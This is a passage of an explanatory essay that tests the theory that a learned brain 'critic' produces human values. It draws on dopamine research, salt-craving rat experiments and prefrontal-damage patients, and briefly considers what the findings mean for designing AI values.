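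The critic may in turn use the world model. In a procedure called sensory preconditioning, an animal meets two neutral cues one after the other, such as a tone and then a light. Later it learns that the light means food. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that if the experimenter then plays the tone, dopamine neurons respond to it, although the tone has never come before food. If the critic only stored estimates, its estimate for the tone would still be 0, because the light had no value when it followed the tone. The brain must have combined the two lessons. People who value freedom mostly didn't learn to do so by having freedom paired with a reward like food, so a critic that can draw on a world model is a much better candidate for producing human values than one that can't.

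### Where the critic would be

A brain that computes the prediction error needs a measure of reward, a measure of how predicted value is changing, somewhere to add them, and a way to send the result back to the areas that made the prediction. Schultz and colleagues proposed that the adding happens at the dopamine neurons, which receive input from many regions. They left open which of those regions hold the predictions.

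Herd puts the critic in the amygdala, a small structure best known for its role in fear, and in related areas beneath the cortex. He cites a 2020 computer model that he developed with Mollick and other colleagues. He assigns the actor to the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose account of the brain resembles Herd's, instead makes the basal ganglia part of the system that evaluates thoughts. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd calls this a difference in terminology.

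Others divide the striatum between the critic and the actor. In 2004 O'Doherty and colleagues scanned people's brains as they learned to expect rewards. Activity in the lower part, the ventral striatum, followed the prediction error whether or not people had to choose between actions, while activity in the upper part, the dorsal striatum, did so mainly when they had to choose. We would expect this pattern if the ventral striatum belonged to the critic and the dorsal striatum to the actor. But this division puts part of the critic inside the basal ganglia, which Herd assigned to the actor, so the disagreement is not only about terminology.

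Many other brain regions are candidates for the critic. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* lists studies that found value-related signals in the amygdala, two regions of the prefrontal cortex, both parts of the striatum, the parietal cortex and an area involved in planning movements. Some of these regions may only receive a prediction computed elsewhere. For example, a region that controls whether you reach for a cup of coffee needs an estimate of how good the coffee is, even if another region computes it.

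The claim that the brain has a critic hardly depends on the critic's location, since a critic could be spread over five regions. Location matters more for Herd's plan to edit a system's values in a single component, because the brain does not obviously have such a component.

### Beyond food and juice

In remarks quoted by the British Neuroscience Association, Schultz described the dopamine system as the reason people want a bigger house, a bigger car or a promotion. Nobody has recorded dopamine neurons in a person considering a promotion, but the evidence does extend somewhat beyond food and juice rewards.

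Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) found that monkeys wanted to know in advance how much water they would get, and that their dopamine neurons responded to a signal that this information was coming. A critic that predicted only water would not explain that response. Suppose a monkey has an equal chance of a large drink worth 1 and a tiny one worth 0, so the predicted value is 0.5. The signal should leave the prediction at 0.5, because knowing sooner adds no water on average, and the critic would produce no error. One explanation is that information is itself an innate reward, which would fit Sotala's view that curiosity is rewarding. The brain's reward function would then include something much more abstract than sugar.

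Herd's evidence about social reward is Wake and Izuma's 2017 brain-imaging study, *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*. The critic theory requires a common code, since a critic has to weigh a friend's approval against a sum of money. But the scanner measured blood oxygen, which changes over several seconds, while a dopamine burst lasts a fraction of a second. Each point in the image also reflects all the activity of a great many neurons, not only dopamine. So a scan can show that approval and money affect the same area in similar ways, but not that they do so through a prediction error, or whether the brain's valuing of approval is learned or innate.

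Abstract values would be even harder to study. If a scanner picks up more activity in the ventral striatum when someone reads the word "freedom" than when they read "cardboard", their critic may be giving freedom a high predicted value, but they might also be paying more attention or remembering a holiday. A better experiment would check whether the activity predicts how much each person will give up for some particular freedom, and whether it changes after experiences that should change a critic's predictions. Even then, the activity might not cause the choice.

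More direct measurements in people are rare because they require electrodes in the brain, which doctors insert only for medical reasons. Dudhabhate and Costa cite one such study, by Kishida and colleagues in 2016, which tracked dopamine in the human striatum over fractions of a second. Dopamine levels reflected a mixture of two errors, one about the reward people received and another about the reward they could have received. The basic formula doesn't include the second error, which seems a lot like regret. No one has come closer to observing a critic in the human brain, but the study used only simple rewards.

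### Dopamine as a signal of causes

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough challenge to the standard theory. A critic estimates how much reward usually follows a cue, but Jeong and colleagues think the brain works backward from a reward and learns what usually came before it.

Looking forward from a cue to a reward can give a different answer from looking backward from a reward to its cause. Suppose that sugar follows every tone but also turns up at other times. The tone predicts sugar perfectly, but looking backward, many of the rewards had no tone before them, so the tone is a poor candidate for their cause. Looking backward is also less work, because an animal encounters far more sights and sounds than rewards. On this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth finding, including rewards and cues that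 the animal has learned to treat as causes of reward.

The researchers measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the ventral striatum where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest. They ran eleven tests in mice, most with seven or eight animals, and chose situations where the two theories predicted different results. Six of the tests went as follows.

| What the researchers did | Prediction-error theory expects | Backward-looking theory expects | Result |
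|---|---|---|---|
| Gave inexperienced mice drops of sugar water at random times | The response to sugar shrinks with experience | It grows | It grew in every mouse |
| Compared short and long waits between drops | A larger response after a short wait | A larger response after a long wait | Larger after a long wait |
| Lengthened the delay between a tone and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the tone falls | It hardly changes | No significant change |
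| Stopped giving sugar after the tone | The response to the tone fades as the mice stop licking | It outlasts the licking | It outlasted the licking |
| Sometimes played a second tone before the first tone's sugar had come | A negative response to the second tone | A positive but weaker one | Positive but weaker |
| Suppressed dopamine from the second of two cues until the sugar came | The mice do not learn | They learn, but more slowly | Every mouse learned |

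The first result is particularly hard for the standard theory to explain. A reward is most surprising when an animal has no way of expecting it, so the response should have been largest at the start. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they probably did not have to learn to like sugar. The theory also has trouble with the order of learning. In one mouse, the dopamine response to the tone was present by day 4, but the mouse did not start licking in anticipation until day 12. If one predicted value controlled both, they should have appeared closer together, although a defender of the theory could say that a mouse licks only when its prediction is strong enough.

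Whether other results fit the standard theory depends on how the critic divides up time. In a further test, sugar still always followed the tone, but the mice also received sugar at random between tones. The response to the tone fell faster than when the researchers stopped the sugar altogether. If the critic ignored the time between tones, the theory would predict no change. But suppose the critic also learns a predicted value for waiting, and the free sugar raises this from 0 to 0.4. If the tone still has a predicted value of 1, the error when it sounds drops from 1 to 0.6, so the theory predicts a fall.

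Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every possible assumption about how animals divide up time, and say that the freedom to choose such assumptions makes the theory unfalsifiable at present. That counts more against how people defend the theory than in favour of the alternative.

The classic experiments don't settle the matter either. In simulations, the backward-looking algorithm reproduced the burst that moves from the reward to the cue, the dip when the reward fails to come, blocking, and Steinberg and colleagues' laser result. Findings still conflict directly on whether the burst moves back gradually through the delay, as in the earlier example with the light and the pause. Amo and colleagues reported in 2022 that it does, but Jeong and colleagues saw no such movement in their mice.

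Garr, Cheng and colleagues tested the idea in rats in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* (2023). Each of two cues predicted a different food, and the researchers then also gave one of the foods for free. The rats lost interest only in the cue for that food. A critic that combined all food into one number should have lowered the value of both cues, because the free food made the time spent waiting for either cue more valuable. This counts against a single critic, but it is not independent support for the backward-looking theory, because Jeong and another researcher from the 2022 paper took part in the study.

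Under the backward-looking theory, the brain would still have a learned estimate of coming reward, but dopamine would not be the error that trains it. The theory's algorithm uses Bayes' rule to convert what it has learned into a forward prediction. In a simple case, this only requires counting. If a tone came before 8 of the last 10 rewards, and the tone sounded 16 times in all, then reward followed the tone half the time.

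Predicted values should fade when rewards stop, but some human values don't. The test in which the sugar stopped is relevant to this older problem. Jeong and colleagues explain the lasting dopamine response by saying that a backward association changes only when a reward arrives, so nothing revises it once the rewards stop. That might help explain how honesty could stay attractive through years when it brings no reward. But the mice stopped licking even though their dopamine still responded to the tone, whereas the honest person keeps being honest.

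### Dopamine without value

Dopamine also responds to things that have no obvious value. The 1997 paper mentioned bursts to new sights and sounds that wore off after a few presentations. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found the same fading response in mice to new cues that predicted nothing. They linked it to latent inhibition, in which animals are slow to learn about a cue they have often met without consequence. A defender of the critic can say that novelty is an innate reward, as with the monkeys' wish for information, but this makes the list of innate rewards still longer.

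Some punishments also excite dopamine neurons. Herd suggests that this draws the animal's attention to whatever might have caused the punishment, so that it can avoid it next time. He thinks such results add to the standard account without changing it much. His explanation is close to Jeong's theory, though he could not have intended this, because in both dopamine prompts a search for causes.

Coddington and colleagues proposed in 2023 that dopamine instead sets the rate of learning. In the formula for updating the critic, it would then correspond to α rather than to the error δ. A burst would increase how much the brain learns from an event, without indicating that the event was better than expected.

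In 2025 Greenstreet and colleagues described a dopamine signal in mice that reinforces actions but carries no information about their value. The signal is strong when an animal does something unusual for the situation, and it makes the animal more likely to do it again. A commuter who took the same route for a few weeks for no particular reason could form a habit this way. If some habits form through repetition, without training from the critic, then the critic controls less of behaviour than Herd supposed.

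Hayden and Niv went further in 2021 and questioned whether the brain stores economic values at all. An animal can do without them by learning directly which action to favour in each situation, much as some algorithms for training chatbots adjust the policy without a critic. A shopper can also choose between two coats by noticing that one is warmer and the other cheaper, without giving either a score. On this view, a neuron whose activity rises with the value of an option might be tracking something that correlates with value, such as attention or readiness to move.

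This argument is a useful warning against inferring a critic from every brain area that responds to reward. But it doesn't easily account for the gambling monkeys, whose neurons tracked the worth of extra juice in a task that involved no choice. It is hard to see why those neurons would do so if the brain had no scale of worth.

### One critic or several

Defenders of the prediction-error theory have repaired it before. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the error should be zero. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a simple repair, which assumes that predicted value climbs more and more steeply near the goal. If the value is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 over four steps, without discounting, the errors between them are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which form a ramp. This does not explain why learning fails to remove those errors, when it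 did remove them in the example with the light and the food. Researchers were still proposing new explanations of the ramps in 2026.

A larger change to the theory is to drop the assumption that all dopamine neurons carry the same signal. Neurons that project to different areas have different genes and different patterns of activity, and many of these patterns do not look like prediction errors. Some neurons respond when an animal gets a different reward from the one it expected, even if the two are equally good. Dabney and colleagues proposed in 2020 that some dopamine neurons work from optimistic predictions and others from pessimistic ones, so that together they represent a range of possible rewards instead of an average. Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that the neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, several groups now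 think the brain runs multiple value estimates in parallel.

Dudhabhate and Costa don't think this resolves every challenge to the standard theory. They consider the most serious challenge to be findings that dopamine supports learning without any reward, and they expect the field either to improve the theory significantly or to abandon it. One option they discuss is that dopamine still signals prediction errors, but about many features of the world, of which value is only one.

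The simplest version of the claim's first statement, in which one critic sends one error through all the dopamine neurons, therefore looks wrong. But the evidence doesn't justify concluding that the brain has no critic. Animals clearly learn to expect rewards, dopamine in at least one pathway often behaves like the error in those expectations, and stimulating or suppressing it changes what animals learn. Even Jeong's alternative includes a learned prediction of reward. Several partial critics, which draw on a world model and share their teaching signal with other kinds of learning, fit the results better than a single critic or none.

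Several critics could also explain some of the inner conflict that troubled Sotala, who suspected separate systems for short-term and long-term reward. Suppose a cigarette brings a smoker a reward of 1 now, and turning it down brings 10 after five steps. A critic with a discount factor of 0.5 values turning it down at about 0.3, less than the cigarette, while one with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at about 5.9, more than the cigarette. Both critics are correct about the rewards, and neither is a better candidate for the smoker's real values. An engineer who copied this arrangement and then pressed Herd's button would have to decide which critics to set and what should happen when they disagree.

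## Rats that suddenly want salt they have only known as unpleasant

The reward an animal gets from a food can depend on the state of its body. Salt is an extreme case, because a strong salt solution disgusts a healthy rat but attracts one that is short of sodium. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that rats' dopamine neurons fired below their usual rate when the rats tasted a salty solution under normal conditions. After the researchers depleted the rats' sodium, the same taste produced a larger burst of firing than sugar had.

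A critic could learn about this change after the animal tasted salt in its new state. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats need that experience. Sotala had counted rats' sudden liking for salt as a sign that feelings behave like predicted values, but the simplest kind of critic would not produce that liking.

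### The lever and the salt

The researchers fitted twelve rats with tubes that could squirt liquid into their mouths, because rats rarely drink very salty water by choice. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, the rats got a squirt of 9% salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever with a different sound was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The squirts came regardless of what the rats did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

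One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs, furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, which imitate the body's signals of a severe sodium shortage. The rats had never been in this state. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed, gripped and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, although none had tasted salt since the injections.

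The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the control lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. Robinson and Berridge accept that nibbling the sugar lever may have prepared the rats to find another lever attractive. But that does not explain why the rats chose the salt lever over the control lever.

The researchers also scored slow-motion video of the rats' faces. Over 80% of the rats licked their paws or stuck out their tongues while the salt lever was out, as rats do when something tastes good. Later that day the salt squirts resumed, and the rats clearly enjoyed them. But the rats did not approach the lever any more than they had before tasting the salt.

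When the researchers tested the rats again five days later, after their sodium had recovered, the lever had lost most of its attraction. The rats had not tasted the 9% solution since the day they enjoyed it, but they had been free to drink a weaker salt solution in their home cages while the craving wore off. They may have learned something about salt in that time, a complication that does not affect the first test.

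### In the brain

Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, had already found a similar change in the brain. Their experiment, which Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) describe in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, used tones instead of levers. Tindell's team recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. At first only the tone for sugar made these neurons fire strongly. When the rats craved salt for the first time, the tone for salt made the neurons fire at least as strongly as the tone for sugar did, again before the rats had tasted any salt in that state. The response to a meaningless control tone did not change.

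Rats cannot approach or nibble a tone, so those movements probably did not cause the extra firing. But firing rates cannot fall below zero, so the recordings could not show whether the tone's value had risen from negative to positive or only from zero to positive. The rats that first fled from the lever and then gnawed it are better evidence of a reversal.

Robinson and Berridge used another 21 rats, in four groups, to look for Fos, a protein that appears in neurons after they have been active. The salt lever and the craving together raised Fos in the nucleus accumbens and in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the craving alone caused no significant rise in the midbrain area. With about five rats in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results suggest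 that the dopamine system responded to the combination of the lever and the craving.

### Why a stored score predicts the wrong behaviour

Suppose a squirt of salt gives a normal rat a reward of −1, and training has given the lever a predicted value of −1. When the lever first reappears after the injections, the rat has had no experience that could change that value. If the critic stores only one value per cue, the rat should therefore back away.

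Repeatedly showing the lever without salt would not make its predicted value positive. At a learning rate of 0.5, the value would go from −1 to −0.5 and then −0.25, getting closer to 0 but never rising above it. The rat might eventually stop avoiding the lever, but it would have no reason to gnaw it.

The rat has to taste the salt before the lever can gain a positive value. If a squirt now brings a reward of 1, the first squirt produces an error of 1 − (−1) = 2 and raises the lever's predicted value to 0. The second raises it to 0.5. So the rat should be indifferent after one squirt and attracted after two, but the real rats were attracted before the first squirt.

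A defender of the learned-critic view could propose that the critic takes the state of the body as an input, so that it can learn one value for salt when the rat is healthy and another when it is short of sodium. But the critic would still need some experience of eating salt while the rat was short of sodium. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, suggests that the rats might occasionally have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty feed, and that their critics might have generalised from that.

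Hidden lessons of this kind do seem to occur. Rats usually have to drink sugar water while thirsty before they will work harder for it when thirsty, but they don't need this experience if the sugar water is very dilute. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine suggested that dilute sugar water tastes like plain water, which the rats had often drunk while thirsty. Byrnes thinks it is worth checking whether a hidden lesson also explains the salt result, though he does not think this is the most likely explanation. If it is correct, an ordinary critic that senses the body's state could explain the rats' behaviour after all.

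### Adjusting the score

Zhang and colleagues keep the learned value but adjust it when the animal meets the cue, using a factor κ (kappa) that depends on the animal's bodily state. κ is 1 if the animal is in the same state as during training, above 1 if it needs the reward more, and between 0 and 1 if it needs the reward less. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates proposed in the 1980s that cues and bodily states combine in this way. For example, the smell of a bakery is more tempting before lunch than after.

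The simplest version multiplies the learned reward by κ. If a food cue has a learned reward of 1, a hungry animal with κ = 3 values it at 3, and a full one with κ = 0.2 values it at 0.2. But a positive κ can't change the sign of the learned reward. If the salt lever has a learned reward of −1, κ = 10 would turn it into −10, and the rats should have fled even faster.

A negative multiplier would change it but would cause another problem. Suppose three salt solutions, from mild to very strong, have learned values of −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 makes the most disgusting one the best. Zhang and colleagues think that real reversals tend to keep the order, so that the least bad option becomes the most attractive. For these cases they add the logarithm of κ instead:

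W(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here W(s) is how strongly the cue attracts the animal now, r is the reward it has learned to associate with the cue, and γV(s′) is the discounted predicted value of what comes next, which is 0 in this example. When κ is 1, its natural logarithm is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. When κ is 10, its natural logarithm is about 2.3, so the lever's value rises from −1 to 1.3. The values of the three solutions become 1.3, 0.3 and −0.7, in the same order as before.

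This gives the right behaviour, but only because κ can be as large as the result requires. The factor also has to apply to salt and not to sugar, or the sugar lever would have become more attractive too. So the brain must have stored that this lever predicts salt. A score of −1 does not contain that information, since a lever that predicted a mild electric shock could have the same score.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, put this information into the critic by giving it a separate prediction for each type of reward. The total value of a situation is then:

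V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Each V is a learned prediction of one type of reward, and each m is the animal's current need for that reward. Suppose the salt lever predicts 1 unit of salt and no sugar. If m for salt is −1 in a healthy rat and 1 in a rat short of sodium, the lever's value changes from −1 to 1 as soon as m does. The sugar lever keeps its value, and the rat doesn't need to relearn anything.

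This model requires dopamine neurons to carry different errors for different rewards. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 neurons and found that some responded more to cues for banana and others more to cues for juice. The researchers call the test preliminary because all 19 neurons came from one monkey. The idea fits the finding by Garr and colleagues that free food put rats off only the cue for that food.

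Dopamine responses to a cue can also change without new learning about it. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) let rats eat a food until they no longer wanted it. Cues for that food then released less dopamine, even though the rats had not experienced the cues and the food together in the meantime. This makes it harder to argue that the critic's output stays fixed and that hunger affects only a later stage of the decision.

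### Working out the outcome

Dayan and Berridge explain the salt result with a world model. The rat has learned that the lever leads to an intensely salty taste, and it evaluates that taste according to its current bodily state instead of using a value it stored earlier. Kenyan elephants might do something similar. Robinson and Berridge cite reports that elephants that have chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave later follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the salt.

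But a rat can know that salt is coming without knowing that salt is now good. Dayan and Berridge recognise this. They compare planning to searching a tree whose leaves are possible outcomes with their values, and note that the rats' experience had given them no leaf for "nice saltiness". A world model learned from experience could predict the taste perfectly and still represent it as disgusting.

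The planner could get the missing value by using the brain's real reward function to calculate the response to salt in the present state. AlphaZero, an AI program that plays board games, can do something like this when it uses the true rules to check whether an imagined position is a win. Byrnes's *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020) argues that a brain probably can't, because its reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, on hormones and on calculations in several regions. It is hard to see how the brain could run all of that on an imagined meal.

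An experiment by Dickinson and Balleine also suggests that rats can't freely consult their reward function. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested them when thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training strongly preferred the lever. So the first group apparently did not know that sugar water is especially good for a thirsty rat, even though their bodies would have responded to it that way.

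### A learned prediction and an innate response

To explain this, Byrnes proposes that a learned part of the brain predicts bodily events such as a salty taste, and that signals from the taste buds correct it whenever it is wrong. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive this prediction and treat the current thought as good if salt is expected and the body is short of it. On this account, the injections changed the rats' innate response to the prediction but not the prediction itself.

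This resembles Millidge's separate predictions with changing weights, but in Byrnes's account the critic itself is another learned predictor, which estimates how good things will be overall. He thinks it can predict much further ahead than the predictors of bodily events can. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever went back into the wall. In the thirst experiment, the rats had to press a lever, walk to the drink and push open a flap. If drinking was too many seconds away to be predicted when the rat was deciding whether to press, the innate circuits had no prediction to respond to.

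Balleine had noticed a difference like this in an earlier study. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it eagerly when they were full, but they did not open the flap in front of the food. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt sick only when he got close to the stalls.

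A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague is an apparent counterexample. Rats put into a state of salt craving pressed a lever more, even though they had to walk to a drink after pressing it. But the increase was the same whether the lever had given them salt water or plain water during training, as long as salt water had been available in the cage. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, that innate circuits responded by increasing their motivation in general, and that pressing the lever was the obvious thing to do. On this explanation, the rats were motivated by the expectation of salt but had no plan to get it.

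In January 2026 Byrnes qualified the timing explanation, adding that some bodily predictions seem to reach further ahead in people. After Dickinson had gagged on the watermelon, even the thought of eating one much later would probably have turned his stomach. Byrnes also warns that experiments like these are an indirect way to learn how the brain works, because several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

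### What a copy of the learned part would leave out

Suppose an engineer could copy everything the rats had learned into a machine, but not their innate circuits. If Byrnes is right, the machine would predict a salty taste when it saw the lever, but nothing in it would determine whether the taste was good or bad. If the engineer instead copied only a single stored score of −1, the machine would avoid the lever even when it needed salt to survive. Neither machine would want salt as the rat does, because that want depends on a learned prediction, an innate rule and the current state of the body.

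So at least some wants are not stored in a critic. The claim that a learned critic produces human values can still hold if "the critic's output" means a value that the brain works out afresh each time, but then you couldn't tell what the animal wants by inspecting only the critic's learned connections. Herd's plan to set an AI system's values by strengthening connections to its critic would face the same problem if the system also had needs that changed how it used the critic's predictions.

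It is less clear how much of this applies to honesty or freedom, because taste receptors can't train a predictor for them. Byrnes gives the example of someone whose crush will date them only once they have a proper job. Two months later, the hope of romance still motivates them to spell-check a cover letter, but it doesn't make their heart race. If distant aims mostly depend on the long-range critic, the salt experiment counts more strongly against the claim's account of hunger and thirst than against its account of abstract values.

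The experiment is also an unusually clear example of a goal being in place before an animal needs it. AI designers would like to give systems goals that likewise cover situations they never meet in training. In 2020 Byrnes suggested that designers could train a separate predictor to recognise when a system was thinking about some labelled property, then reward the system for having the right thoughts, though he was not sure this was a good idea. The rat's predictor works because taste buds reliably detect salt, and designers would need an equally reliable signal for a property such as honesty.

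## People whose brain damage cut feeling off from decisions

Brain damage allows a rough test of the claim in people. If a critic produces human values, damage to it should change what a person cares about or does, even if memory and intelligence survive. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, described what sounds like such a case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He had read about a man who lost all emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions.

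Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function, the usual term in machine learning for what a critic computes. Sutskever broadly agreed, and thought the case might mean that emotions modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution hard-coded.

Emotions could do this in several ways. They could be innate rewards that train the critic. They could be the critic's output, as in Sotala's proposal that feelings store predicted value. Or they could adjust a learned value at the moment of choice, much as a shortage of sodium made the salt lever attractive to rats.

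### The man behind the story

The closest published match is EVR, a patient whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he was a father of two and a community leader before surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes. Afterwards he went bankrupt in a venture with a dubious partner and divorced twice in two years. He could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant, according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*.

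Damasio describes a patient called "Elliot" in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot is almost certainly EVR, since both men had the same kind of tumour and business partner, and both divorced twice. The worst of the damage was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

Elliot still had some emotions. He had a quiet sense of humour and rare, brief flashes of anger. But he described how his life had fallen apart so calmly that Damasio felt the story pained him more than it did Elliot. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, Elliot said that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did.

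At work Elliot might spend an afternoon considering whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance to the case, as we would expect if his critic gave every option the same score. But he also put all his savings into the doomed venture after his friends had warned him several times, and a person with no preferences would have had little reason to insist on it. Damasio thought Elliot's lack of feeling might have made all his options look equally good. He also considered that Elliot might not have been able to keep the options in mind long enough to choose between them.

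Standard tests showed almost nothing wrong with Elliot. His IQ was in the superior range, and he easily passed a card-sorting test that many people with frontal lobe damage fail. He could also make sensible estimates of things like the number of giraffes in New York City.

Damasio's colleagues then tested his knowledge of social life. They asked him what someone who had broken a spouse's flower pot could do to prevent a quarrel, and what might happen if a bank teller handed over too much money. He did as well as healthy people on the first question and better on the second. In an interview about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, he scored between the fourth and fifth of five stages of moral reasoning, and most adults do not get past the fourth.

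At the end of one session, after listing plenty of good options, Elliot added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Most of the tests had not required him to choose, and none had made him live with a choice while other people reacted to it, as his job and his marriages did.

By 1994 Damasio's group had studied twelve patients with similar damage, all of whom made poor decisions and had blunted feeling. That makes a coincidence unlikely, but it does not show that the loss of feeling caused the poor decisions, because the same injury could have caused both separately.

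### The gambling task

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a bodily reaction, or the brain's representation of one, that comes with the thought of an action and reflects how good or bad the action's results are likely to be. For example, someone about to lend money to a charming stranger might feel their stomach tighten because a similar loan once ended badly. The feeling works much like a predicted value, since it comes from past outcomes and arrives before the next one. But a critic could work without a bodily reaction, by sending its estimate directly from one part of the brain to another.

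The Iowa gambling task imitates this kind of decision. A player takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins play money, but some also carry a loss. The player knows only that the aim is to finish with as much money as possible.

| | Each of the two $100 decks | Each of the two $50 decks |
|---|---|---|
| Win on every card | $100 | $50 |
| Average loss per card | $125 | $25 |
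| Average result per card | −$25 | +$25 |
| Expected result of taking all 100 cards from such decks | −$2,500 | +$2,500 |

Within each pair, one deck has small, frequent losses and the other has large, rare ones. In one of the $100 decks, the first nine cards only pay out, and the tenth pays $100 but also carries a $1,250 loss. A player tracking that deck's average result would rate it at +$100 a card after nine cards and −$25 after ten.

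In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave the task to healthy people and to patients with prefrontal damage. The healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks. They also began to sweat slightly before taking a card from a bad deck, which the researchers detected by measuring how well their skin conducted electricity. Patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the bad decks and never developed this response, although some correctly identified the bad decks. Bechara and colleagues argued that unconscious bodily signals guide healthy people before they understand the game, and that knowledge without such signals may not be enough to choose well.

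These results also limit what evolution could have hard-coded. The human genome doesn't encode a fear of one particular deck of cards, so the players must have learned it within the hour. At most, evolution could have supplied the dislike of losing and a mechanism that attaches this dislike to whatever comes before a loss.

### What healthy players know

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players knew as little as they seemed to. Bechara and colleagues had asked open questions, such as what the players knew about the game. Maia and McClelland questioned 20 students after the first 20 cards and then after every ten, asking them to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the one deck they would keep.

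Each time, most students could already identify one of the two decks that had given them the best results so far. They identified a good deck more reliably than they chose one, perhaps because some were still exploring. Those who chose well could nearly always give a reason that justified the choice. Their choices could therefore be explained without an unconscious signal, though Maia and McClelland did not claim to have ruled one out.

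The sweating may also have reflected how much a deck's results varied rather than how bad the deck was, since the bad decks had the most variable results. When Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks varied most, players sweated more before choosing the good decks, and still chose them. Damasio and his colleagues answered that the sweating might have signalled something good this time. But in that case sweating alone cannot show whether a card is worth taking, and they had not found another bodily signal that could.

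Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had not tested patients or measured skin responses. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, later measured skin responses and knowledge in the same players, and found that better choices followed knowledge of the decks rather than any difference in bodily response. According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, defenders of the hypothesis also point out that critics seem to assume a somatic marker must be unconscious or replace reasoning.

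The critic theory doesn't depend much on whether the estimate is conscious or passes through the body. The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the bodily route and notes that, on Damasio's own account, the body reacts only after the brain has evaluated the event. A critic would perform that evaluation. But Maia and McClelland's result weakens the task as evidence for a critic, because players who know what each deck pays could choose by simple reasoning.

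### Learning a preference and giving it up

Bechara and colleagues thought the patients chose badly because they ignored the future. Maia and McClelland object that each card's loss comes with the card, so players don't need to look ahead. Even a learner with a discount factor of 0, which counts only the next reward, could learn which decks to avoid. So the game does not test the long chains of prediction that a critic would need to learn to value honesty.

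They prefer another explanation, that the patients struggle to abandon a preference once formed. The $100 decks look best at first, so a player has to change their mind to do well. Rolls and colleagues had tested this more directly in 1994, with two patterns on a touch screen. Touching one pattern won a point and touching the other lost a point, until the researchers swapped them. Patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes could report that the rule had changed, but kept touching the pattern that used to win.

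Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah then studied patients whose damage was restricted to the ventromedial area. These patients learned a first rule normally and had trouble only when it reversed. In a 2005 study, Fellows and Farah also reordered the cards in the gambling task so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. With the new order, the patients did as well overall as healthy people.

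If this area were the brain's only critic, the patients should have failed with the reordered decks too, but they evidently learned from wins and losses which decks were better. A low learning rate would not explain the pattern either, because it would also have slowed their initial learning. The patients behaved more like people who had the new information but did not change what they did.

This fits a brain with several critics, in which the ventromedial area helps new knowledge override an old score. Trouble overriding old scores might also explain more of Elliot's life than a general lack of preferences does. He could have formed a high opinion of his business partner early on and then been unable to revise it based on what his friends told him. Fellows and Farah found that patients who had more trouble with reversals also had more trouble in daily life.

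### Damage before moral learning

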